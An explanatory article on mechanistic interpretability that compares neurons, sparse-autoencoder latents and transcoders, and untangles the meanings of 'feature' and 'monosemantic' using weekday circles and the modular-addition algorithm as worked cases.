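# Computational primitives or useful abstractions: the right level of description in neural network interpretability

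## Background: neurons, features and the reverse-engineering picture

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internals of neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Developers design a network's structure and training procedure. Training then sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody specifies what any one of them is for. Researchers have to decide which parts of the trained network an explanation will mention, and they don't agree on how to decide.

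Suppose a language model has read the words "The parents" and must continue with "are" or "is". Researchers can describe what one of its layers contributes to the choice using neurons, the smallest units in the network's design, or using entries from a dictionary that another, smaller model learns from the layer's activity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons and dictionary entries across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each kind of part, they ranked the parts by their estimated influence on the verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed all the others at their average values. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and it took roughly as many dictionary entries to do the same. Researchers can therefore use either description to predict what the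 model will do, but they may still ask whether it identifies parts that the network really computes with or is only a convenient summary.

### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, three mark a point in a room, and 512 mark a point in a 512-dimensional space, where the same geometry applies. The space that contains a layer's activation vectors is called its activation space. A direction is a vector in that space, and projecting an activation vector onto it gives one number, which measures how far the activation vector points that way.

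Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers read from. Each MLP computes a long list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each one. The simplest is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

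Because the function acts on each entry separately, the axes of this space are special, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls them a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since one could rotate every activation vector in it, adjust the surrounding parameters to compensate, and get the same outputs. There is therefore little reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything by itself, though there is at least some reason to expect it of a single entry in an MLP's activations.

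### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, which means they have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons can arise in several ways.

The simplest reason a neuron might respond to several properties is a rotation. Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes two properties of a text, that it is in French and that it mentions a dog, along two perpendicular directions. If the directions coincide with the neuron axes, each neuron tracks one property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that turning both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both properties, although the properties are no harder to separate.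 Each can still be read along its rotated direction.

Polysemantic neurons can also lower a network's prediction error. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on/off neuron, where each input has exactly one of four equally common properties and each property calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one property, the network predicts perfectly in that case and splits its probability evenly among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two properties, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

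The most influential explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more variables than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions can contain at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because a projection onto one direction also picks up a little of every other variable whose direction overlaps with it. Interference stays low when the variables are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs.

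Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect with just three directions in two dimensions. They place three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other and let each stand for one property. To read the properties back, they project the activation vector onto each arrow and apply a ReLU.

| Properties present, at strength 1 | Activation vector | Projections onto the three arrows | After the ReLU |
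|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one property is present, the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the input becomes indistinguishable from an empty one by any method of reading.

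Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained a small network to compress five artificial properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the properties were always present, the network encoded the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it encoded four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it encoded all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never encoded more properties than they had dimensions. The experiment establishes that superposition occurs in toy networks with known inputs, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

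### The linear representation hypothesis

The arrows in these examples rest on an assumption about how networks encode things, the linear representation hypothesis. In one formula, the activation vector *h* for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

*h*(*x*) ≈ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of property *i* in the input and *w*ᵢ is the direction that encodes it. The properties may be very complicated functions of the text, but they combine into the activation vector by simple addition. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

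Another argument for linear encoding is that a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly encoded property in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, show that this argument joins the claim that properties combine by addition with the separate claim that a projection can read each one back. Suppose there are *m* possible properties and at most *k* are present at once. A layer whose width grows in proportion to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough if any method of reading is allowed, but the required width grows almost with the square of *k* if every property must be readable by projection. In both cases the number of properties can be exponentially larger than the number of neurons, which supports the idea of superposition, but requiring projection puts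 a tighter limit on how many properties can be present together.

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that networks encode many properties as directions, and a strong form, that they encode all properties this way. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for the weak form and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

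### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

If a layer encodes its variables in superposition, looking at neurons one by one will not reveal them, and the directions are unknown. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for estimating them. It is a small model that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. Its two lines of mathematics are:

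*z* = ReLU(*E h* + *a*),  *ĥ* = *D z* + *b*

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The encoder uses the matrix *E* to turn the activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z*. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix *D* is that latent's direction. The vectors *a* and *b* are learned offsets. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is small when the SAE's copy *ĥ* is close to *h*. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is small when few latents are active and their strengths are low. The number λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

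Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on an input, small. They penalise the sum of the strengths instead because a count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient. The SAE could then lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns of *D* to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the columns. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents.

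Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and found many latents that were easier to interpret than the neurons. They took no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of such parts or whether the parts are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although they took similar latents in different networks as a sign that the parts exist beyond any single model. A low loss doesn't settle the question, because neither of its terms measures whether the network uses a latent. Researchers often prefer the word "latent" because "feature" already refers to several different ideas (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

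An SAE describes the state of a layer at one point. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out one computation. MLPs make this difficult because a typical latent depends on many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore explored the transcoder, a wide, sparsely active substitute for an MLP that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes both this kind and a cross-layer transcoder, which takes one MLP's input and predicts contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones.

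Transcoders allow a direct comparison between the two researchers' parts, because neurons and transcoder latents describe the same step of the computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 published transcoders for latents whose input and output directions are both close to those of a single neuron. In late layers of Gemma models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, these latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all latent activity. In those layers, the two researchers would largely be identifying the same parts. The overlap was much smaller in early layers.

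Each description does better on some of the tests where they differ, so a researcher could cite evidence for either. The transcoders reproduced the MLP's numerical output more closely. However, the network's next-word predictions stayed closer to the original when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction than with the transcoders. They also tested 1,500 two-word phrases, choosing the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. In the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly, latents fired on the phrase itself in 76% of cases and neurons in almost none.

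### The network as a compiled program

The idea that a neural network might have one right set of parts owes much to an analogy with software. Olah's (2022) informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares studying neural networks to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns source code with named variables into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without the names. A reverse engineer or a decompiler works back from the binary to something readable.

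| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or direction in activation space |

The analogy suggests how people could understand a network without checking every possible input, of which there are astronomically many. A computer program also has too many possible inputs to check, but people can understand it because its code is a finite description of what happens on every input. A network's parameters are a finite description too, but reading them requires knowing what they act on. A line such as *y* = *x* + 5 explains nothing until the reader knows what *x* and *y* stand for, so a reverse engineer must divide the program's memory into variables and work out what each one means. Olah argues that dividing activations into independently understandable pieces is likewise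 essential to mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues describe this decomposition as the first of three steps, followed by forming hypotheses about what the parts do and testing them.

The analogy also rests on the assumption that training leaves behind something that plays the part of a source program, with variables to recover. A compiled binary had a source program whose variables somebody chose, so there is a fact about whether the reverse engineer has divided up the memory correctly. A network's parameters come from a training process that adjusts them in small steps to reduce error, and nobody chooses variables along the way. Olah states the equivalent premise openly, asking the reader to "assume for a moment" that one can understand networks as operations on a collection of independent, interpretable units. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the source might be a larger,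 sparser network in which every property has its own neuron, and which the real network noisily simulates.

If the assumption holds, an explanation can aim to identify computational primitives, the variables and operations of the algorithm the network runs. Otherwise, it can only offer abstractions, descriptions that omit detail but keep what matters for a stated purpose.

### Three levels of description

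Abstractions can be true, and several true descriptions can fit one machine. The neuroscientist David Marr, for example, distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, and he illustrated them with a cash register.

The first level concerns the problem the device solves and why that problem is the right one. A cash register adds, and addition is the right operation because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The second level concerns the algorithm and how it represents numbers. A register might hold thirty-seven as the decimal digits 37 or the binary digits 100101, and it might add column by column from the right, carrying where necessary. The third level is the physical implementation. Toothed wheels, transistors or a child with a pencil could all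 carry out the same algorithm.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. Knowing that a cash register adds up the prices is enough to predict the total on any working register, but not to tell whether the machine uses decimal or binary digits. That difference matters when a part breaks, because a fault in a decimal column produces a different wrong total from a fault in a binary column.

Researchers have applied the scheme to neural networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to explain why earlier analyses of that task disagreed, since networks with different circuits may share a solution at a more abstract level. The scheme does not fit exactly, because neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes. A mechanic can replace the carrying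 wheel in a cash register with a transistor without changing the rule for carrying. An MLP neuron, however, is part of the implementation and may also be a variable in the algorithm, as the first of the two researchers supposes.

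## What researchers mean by "feature"

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" for an MLP neuron, a direction in the residual stream, an entry in an SAE's dictionary and a variable in the network's algorithm. They also use it for facts about the input, such as a text being in English. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion "central yet elusive". The ambiguity affects the choice between computational primitives and abstractions. A researcher who has shown that a dictionary entry responds to English text may then say that the network computes with an "English feature". Because "feature" can mean either the dictionary entry or a variable in the network's algorithm, readers can easily miss that the second claim is untested.

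### Competing definitions

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and had doubts about all of them. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. But "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that the sum "cat + car" is not, and the same features form reliably in different networks. A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. This would exclude a structure that no biologist has noticed, even if it helps a network predict protein folding. The third defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. It covers properties that current networks mix together in polysemantic neurons, but it is slightly circular, as they admit, and depends on a larger network that may not exist. They advised against settling on any definition too early.

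Many interpretability researchers now define features as the computational primitives of the algorithm the network runs, in line with the compiled-program analogy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives a similar definition. It describes features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism.

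In practice, researchers usually apply a weaker standard, calling something a feature if it is a noticeable property of the input that the network represents, and if changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. Barez and colleagues formalise this by first defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. A feature is then a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the concept and has a causal effect on behaviour associated with it. They add that a concept may have several such structures. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal. A structure can therefore meet their definition without being a basic part of the network's algorithm.

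Theoretical work often avoids the question by assuming that the features exist. Elhage and colleagues chose the properties in their toy networks, so they already knew what the features were. Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that tries to recover the hidden factors behind a set of data, also assumes that true factors exist.

In *Position*, a paper about causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) contrast that assumption with four things interpretability researchers mean by features in practice: individual neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit components. They define a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace, whether a line, a plane or something larger. Whether that subspace means anything is a separate question for experiment.

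Many of these definitions differ because they concern different kinds of thing. In *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, distinguishes between an attribute of the input, the pattern of activity a network uses to represent that attribute, and an element of a tool for discovering such patterns. Smith proposes calling the last an "SAE latent" when the tool is an SAE.

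Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make a similar distinction using two terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal symbol or activity whose function is to encode something, and the content is the external condition that it encodes. On a road sign, the painted arrow is the vehicle and the bend ahead is the content. Questions about content include whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only how words are distributed, and whether it represents anything about its user. Questions about vehicles include whether they align with neurons or with other directions, and how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

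The definitions line up roughly as follows.

| Plain term | What it refers to | Uses of "feature" that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Input property | Something true of the text or image | Smith's attribute of the input; Williams and colleagues' content; Barez and colleagues' concept; all three candidates of Elhage and colleagues |
| Representation | A pattern of activity that encodes a property | Smith's activity pattern; Williams and colleagues' vehicle; Barez and colleagues' geometric structure; the neurons and directions listed by Joshi and colleagues |
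| Latent | An entry in a dictionary that an SAE has learned | Smith's SAE latent; the dictionary elements listed by Joshi and colleagues |
| Computational primitive | A variable or operation of the network's own algorithm | The common answer to a request for a definition; roughly, the fundamental unit of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* |
| Assumed variable | A quantity that a theory takes as given | The inputs of toy networks; the true factors of causal representation learning |

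Some definitions don't fit neatly into these categories. A circuit component could be a representation or a latent, depending on how the researcher built the circuit. The definitions that refer to representations also differ in strictness, since Barez and colleagues require a causal effect and Joshi and colleagues don't require one of their subspaces.

### One sentence, three claims

The sentence "the model has an Arabic feature, number 3242" combines a claim about the input, a claim about the network and a claim about the SAE.

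The claim about the input is that the latent tracks whether text is in the Arabic language. Persian and Urdu use versions of the Arabic script, so a latent that responds to Arabic text might be tracking the script instead. Researchers can check which it tracks by testing it on Persian text and on Arabic spelled in Latin letters. Philosophers have long debated the general problem, which Williams and colleagues illustrate by asking what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things.

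When researchers say a network has a feature, they claim that it represents a property, such as whether a text is in Arabic. A researcher might train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect this property from a layer's activation vectors. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable from the layer. Joshi and colleagues hold that such a correlation does not justify saying that the network represents the property there, because the network might never use the information. An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher could replace the relevant part of the activation vector with its value on French text and see whether the network continues in French. If it does, changing that part causes the switch on the prompts tested, but the network may also have other mechanisms for choosing a language.

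*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts a stricter test as a working hypothesis. Under this test, a network represents addition in some part of itself if that part is active every time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before. This guards against counting a part that is active during addition but doesn't contribute to it. The test could also reject a real representation, since a network with a backup way of computing the answer might still add after the removal.

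The claim about the SAE is that latent 3242 matches the network's representation of Arabic. Suppose that the latent fires on 60 of 100 Arabic passages and on nothing else. Anyone who looks only at the text that activates it will think "Arabic" is the right label. But the latent misses the other 40 passages, and removing it would not change how the network handles them. The network could also represent Arabic in a way that no latent captures. The number 3242 also belongs to one particular SAE. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, even if an SAE reconstructed the activation vectors perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity, its latents would not be uniquely determined.

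Evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Researchers often have a language model describe a latent and then check whether the description predicts when the latent fires on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not confirm the latent's causal role. The check can support the label "Arabic", but supporting the claim about the network requires an intervention. Even all three claims together would not show that being in Arabic is a computational primitive, because the network might derive it from simpler variables or use it only as a summary of many separate variables.

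### Do weekday circles refute linear features?

The same distinctions help with a dispute about the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks encode everything as directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The finding looked like a counterexample because a circle does not fit on a line.

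Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of a model's inputs. A list of two or more numbers is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts *a* and *b* that meet at least one of two conditions. The parts may vary independently, so that their joint distribution is a product:

*p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)

The distribution may also be a mixture of two groups that do not overlap, one of which needs fewer dimensions because *b* is constant throughout it. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of a mixture is dog breeds, with one axis per breed. A multi-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it in either way.

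A smooth circle is irreducible. Its points have coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, even if the axes are rotated. No straight line contains more than two of its points, so describing any sizeable group of them takes both dimensions. Seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, are harder to classify. If the days are equally common, a line through any two points contains two-sevenths of the inputs, which on a strict reading makes the set a mixture.

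Real activations rarely meet exact definitions, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible a feature is. For the weekday points in GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the two axes shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, and the narrow band with the most points contained 47.5% of them. Typical groups of latents were easier to split on both measures.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find circles in language models' activations. An SAE with only two latents for a circle would need both of them active on most inputs. The sparsity penalty discourages that, so the SAE is likely to learn many latents that point in similar directions within the circle's plane. The researchers grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They found circles for weekdays and months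 in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an open model. In GPT-2 they also found a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

To test whether models use the circles, they wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every combination of starting point and duration up to a full cycle.

| Model | Weekday prompts answered correctly, of 49 | Month prompts answered correctly, of 144 |
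|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but cannot do weekday arithmetic. It does about as well on the 49 weekday prompts as random guessing among the days, which would get about 7 right. Finding a representation therefore does not show that a network uses it for a given task.

Engels and colleagues then intervened on the two models that could do the tasks. They located the circle in the activation vector at the word for the day or month, moved the point to where another day or month belongs, and set the rest of the vector to its average. They measured how far the model's preference shifted from the original answer to the answer for the new starting point. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The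 plane that the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral worked nearly as well there as a plane fitted for the purpose. It also worked in layer 6, where the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect.

These results are good evidence that the circle gives the later layers enough information to identify the day in the prompt. They don't show that the circle is the only representation of the day, because setting the rest of the vector to its average would remove any others.

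Whether the circle is "linear" depends on which part of the hypothesis one means. The circle lies in a plane, and the network can add a vector in that plane to the vectors for everything else, so the activation vector is still a sum of parts. One can also write the circle as two directions with strengths cos θ and sin θ. Projection can also identify individual days. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Projecting onto Monday's direction then gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative numbers for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday.

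The circle does conflict with the claim that every representation is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues now say they dispute only this part of the hypothesis. An earlier version of their paper prompted discussion of how non-linear features differ from multi-dimensional ones, and they agree that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Much of the dispute therefore came from using "linear feature" both for a part that adds to others and for a part with only one dimension. Defining a feature as a direction excludes circular features, whatever the network does.

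The remaining disagreement is about computation. If the network uses the circle as one two-dimensional variable, it can compute "two days later" with a single rotation that works from any day. If it uses the seven points as separate states, it might have to learn the answer for each day separately.

Engels and colleagues favour the single variable and describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. When they moved the point to many positions on, inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. That result fits both accounts, because they recorded only the model's top answer, which changes abruptly between days even if the underlying variable is smooth. In a separate test, phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced points shifted towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time.

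Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found seven places on the circle where the model is least sensitive to small changes, one at each weekday. Moving the activation vector steadily around the circle changed the model's behaviour in steps. They also looked for anything the model might represent between the days, but neither the time of day, uncertainty about the day, nor ordinary text filled the gaps. This is stronger evidence than the shifted points, because it concerns how the model responds to intermediate positions as well as where its activations lie. A single rule could still map the seven states to each other, since a rotation by two days moves every weekday exactly onto another.

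Researchers have since looked for multi-dimensional representations more widely. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) describes a variant of the SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. The variant groups its directions into blocks and limits how many blocks are active instead of how many latents, so one block can describe a plane or a larger subspace. It recovered known curved shapes in artificial activations much better than an SAE did. In the vision model DINOv3, the team gave each block 16 dimensions and measured how many it effectively used, averaging over 32,000 concepts. Most concepts were two- to four-dimensional.

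In an older vision model, InceptionV1, researchers had found separate neurons and latents for curves at different angles. A single block captured the whole range of angles, and the neurons and latents found earlier looked like fragments of it. The finding weakens the view that all representations are one-dimensional, although the number of dimensions found depends partly on the method. A method that allows 16 dimensions per concept can find four, while an SAE has to split the same shape among many latents. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that any such method is a hypothesis about how a model structures its representations. A compact geometric description also does not show whether the network computes with the whole shape, which is still disputed for the weekday circle.

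### What "monosemantic" means

Researchers hoped that dictionary learning would replace polysemantic neurons with monosemantic parts, each with a single meaning. Like "feature", the word "monosemantic" is used in several senses. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds five criteria in use and argues that one part can pass some of them and fail others. A hypothetical example is a latent that fires on every mention of Monday and on nothing else, in a model that does weekday arithmetic using a circular representation of the days.

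| Criterion | The "Monday" latent |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Passes |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | Passes |
| A short description covers its behaviour | Passes, with the description "Monday" |
| It plays a single causal role in the computation | Doubtful, because the arithmetic may use the position on the circle, and Monday is one value of that variable |
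| It cannot be split into smaller components | Unclear, because a larger dictionary might have separate latents for Monday in dates and Monday in song titles |

Researchers who apply different criteria may therefore disagree about whether the latent is monosemantic, even if they agree on everything it does. The criterion in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, is whether a part's activation reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern. The Monday latent would do well by that criterion, but the result would show nothing about its role in the arithmetic.

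*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria determine whether a part of a model is monosemantic. The part must correspond to exactly one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes, and splitting it must not give a better explanation "at the chosen level of grain". The paper treats other criteria as inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or as properties that make a part easier for people to understand.

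Requiring a part to match a single causal variable points towards computational primitives, because it assumes that the computation has such variables. Whether a part needs further decomposition depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know whether a model recognises dates may not need a finer division than "names a weekday", while someone studying weekday arithmetic needs to separate the days. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same part is monosemantic, and both be right.

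An early numerical score makes this dependence visible. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) scores a neuron by dividing its strongest response to any feature by the sum of its responses to all of them, ignoring negative ones:

*r*ᵢ = maxⱼ *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ)))

Here *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) is the response of neuron *i* when only feature *j* is present, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The paper generally counts a neuron as monosemantic if its score exceeds 0.999. The score depends on the list of features. A neuron that responds equally to all seven day names scores one-seventh, or about 0.14, if the list has a separate entry for each day, and 1 if it has the single entry "names a day of the week". The score has a definite value in a toy network because the researchers choose the list in advance, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

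Smith runs into a similar difficulty in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith uses "monosemanticity assumption" for the idea that every variable a network represents will have a single meaning in a good description, and says this idea is difficult to state precisely. People with different purposes may well disagree about which description is good.

### A naming convention and its limits

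Smith proposes keeping "feature" for input properties and their representations, and using "SAE latent" for the entries of a dictionary. The DeepMind team adopted this usage in its report on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models. The main benefit is that researchers can discuss an SAE's latents without assuming that they correspond to what the network uses.

The proposal still uses one word for both the vehicle and the content, which Williams and colleagues want to keep apart. A stricter convention avoids "feature" wherever a plainer term will do. It uses "input property" for what is true of the text, "representation" for the activity that encodes it, "latent" for the dictionary entry, and "computational primitive" only for a variable or operation of the network's own algorithm. Giving the SAE's name with the latent's number, and stating how many dimensions a representation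 has, prevents further confusion.

Under this convention, the sentence about Arabic might become "latent 3242 of this SAE fires on most Arabic text and rarely on anything else, and removing it makes the model less likely to continue in Arabic". This wording commits the speaker to less and makes clear which experiments the speaker needs to have done. A researcher who uses "monosemantic" should likewise state the criterion and the level of grain.

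Joshi and colleagues say that the ambiguity of "feature" reflects "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis", and better names would not resolve that disagreement. Two researchers can both write "latent 3242" and still differ over whether it corresponds to anything the network uses. They can both call the weekday circle a two-dimensional representation and differ over whether the network treats it as one variable or seven states. Settling these questions requires working out the computation itself, which researchers have come closest to doing in small networks trained on arithmetic.

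## Computational primitives: the case of modular addition

Suppose a researcher claims that a network adds numbers the way people do on paper, column by column. This is a claim about computational primitives, the variables and operations of the algorithm the network itself runs, and four conditions must hold for it to be true. The variables it names, such as the carried digit, must be present in the network's activations. Later steps must use them, so that changing the carried digit changes the next column. The network must perform the named operations rather than look up each sum in a memorised table. Finally, the account must hold on sums that the researcher did not use to find it. GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle, but this meets only the first condition because the model can't do weekday arithmetic.

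Researchers have tested such claims most thoroughly on small networks trained to do modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network got the training pairs right and failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it had done more than memorize the sums it had seen.

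### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. Each circle has a frequency *k*, a whole number that sets the angle between consecutive numbers to *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* sits at angle *wa*. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Look up the positions of the two inputs, cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
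2. Combine them into the position of the sum:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder. The algorithm doesn't have to divide by 113 separately, because 113 steps around the circle always make a whole number of turns.

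Take 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17, and use frequency 14. Each step is then about 44.6 degrees. After removing whole turns, 50 sits at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. Their cosines are 0.341 and 0.849, and their sines are 0.940 and −0.528. The second step gives

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.786
sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = 0.940 × 0.849 − 0.341 × 0.528 ≈ 0.619

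These are the coordinates of a point at 38.2 degrees, the position of 17 on the circle. The answer 17 therefore scores 1 and 18 scores 0.71, but 9 and 25 both score 0.998 because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost one full turn. A network that used only this circle could easily confuse them with 17.

The trained network solves this problem by adding up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 9 and 25 each score about 1.4.

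### Evidence from the trained network

To check whether the variables are present, Nanda and colleagues used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The vectors the network had learned for the 113 numbers contained only six sizeable frequencies out of a possible 56, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights connecting the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 answers depended almost entirely on ten directions in the space of neuron activations, two for each of these five frequencies. Projecting the activations onto these directions closely approximated cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)), explaining 93% to 98% of the variance.

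The network also depends on these variables. When the researchers kept only the ten directions, its prediction error fell by half. When they removed the ten directions and kept everything else, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also clearly worsened performance, while removing any other frequency did not.

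The account also holds for pairs outside the training set. A sum of five cosine scores, each with one fitted weight, explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores for every answer to every pair, more than 1.4 million scores in all. Few explanations of neural networks are checked on every possible input. Networks with other prime moduli and other numbers of layers gave broadly similar results.

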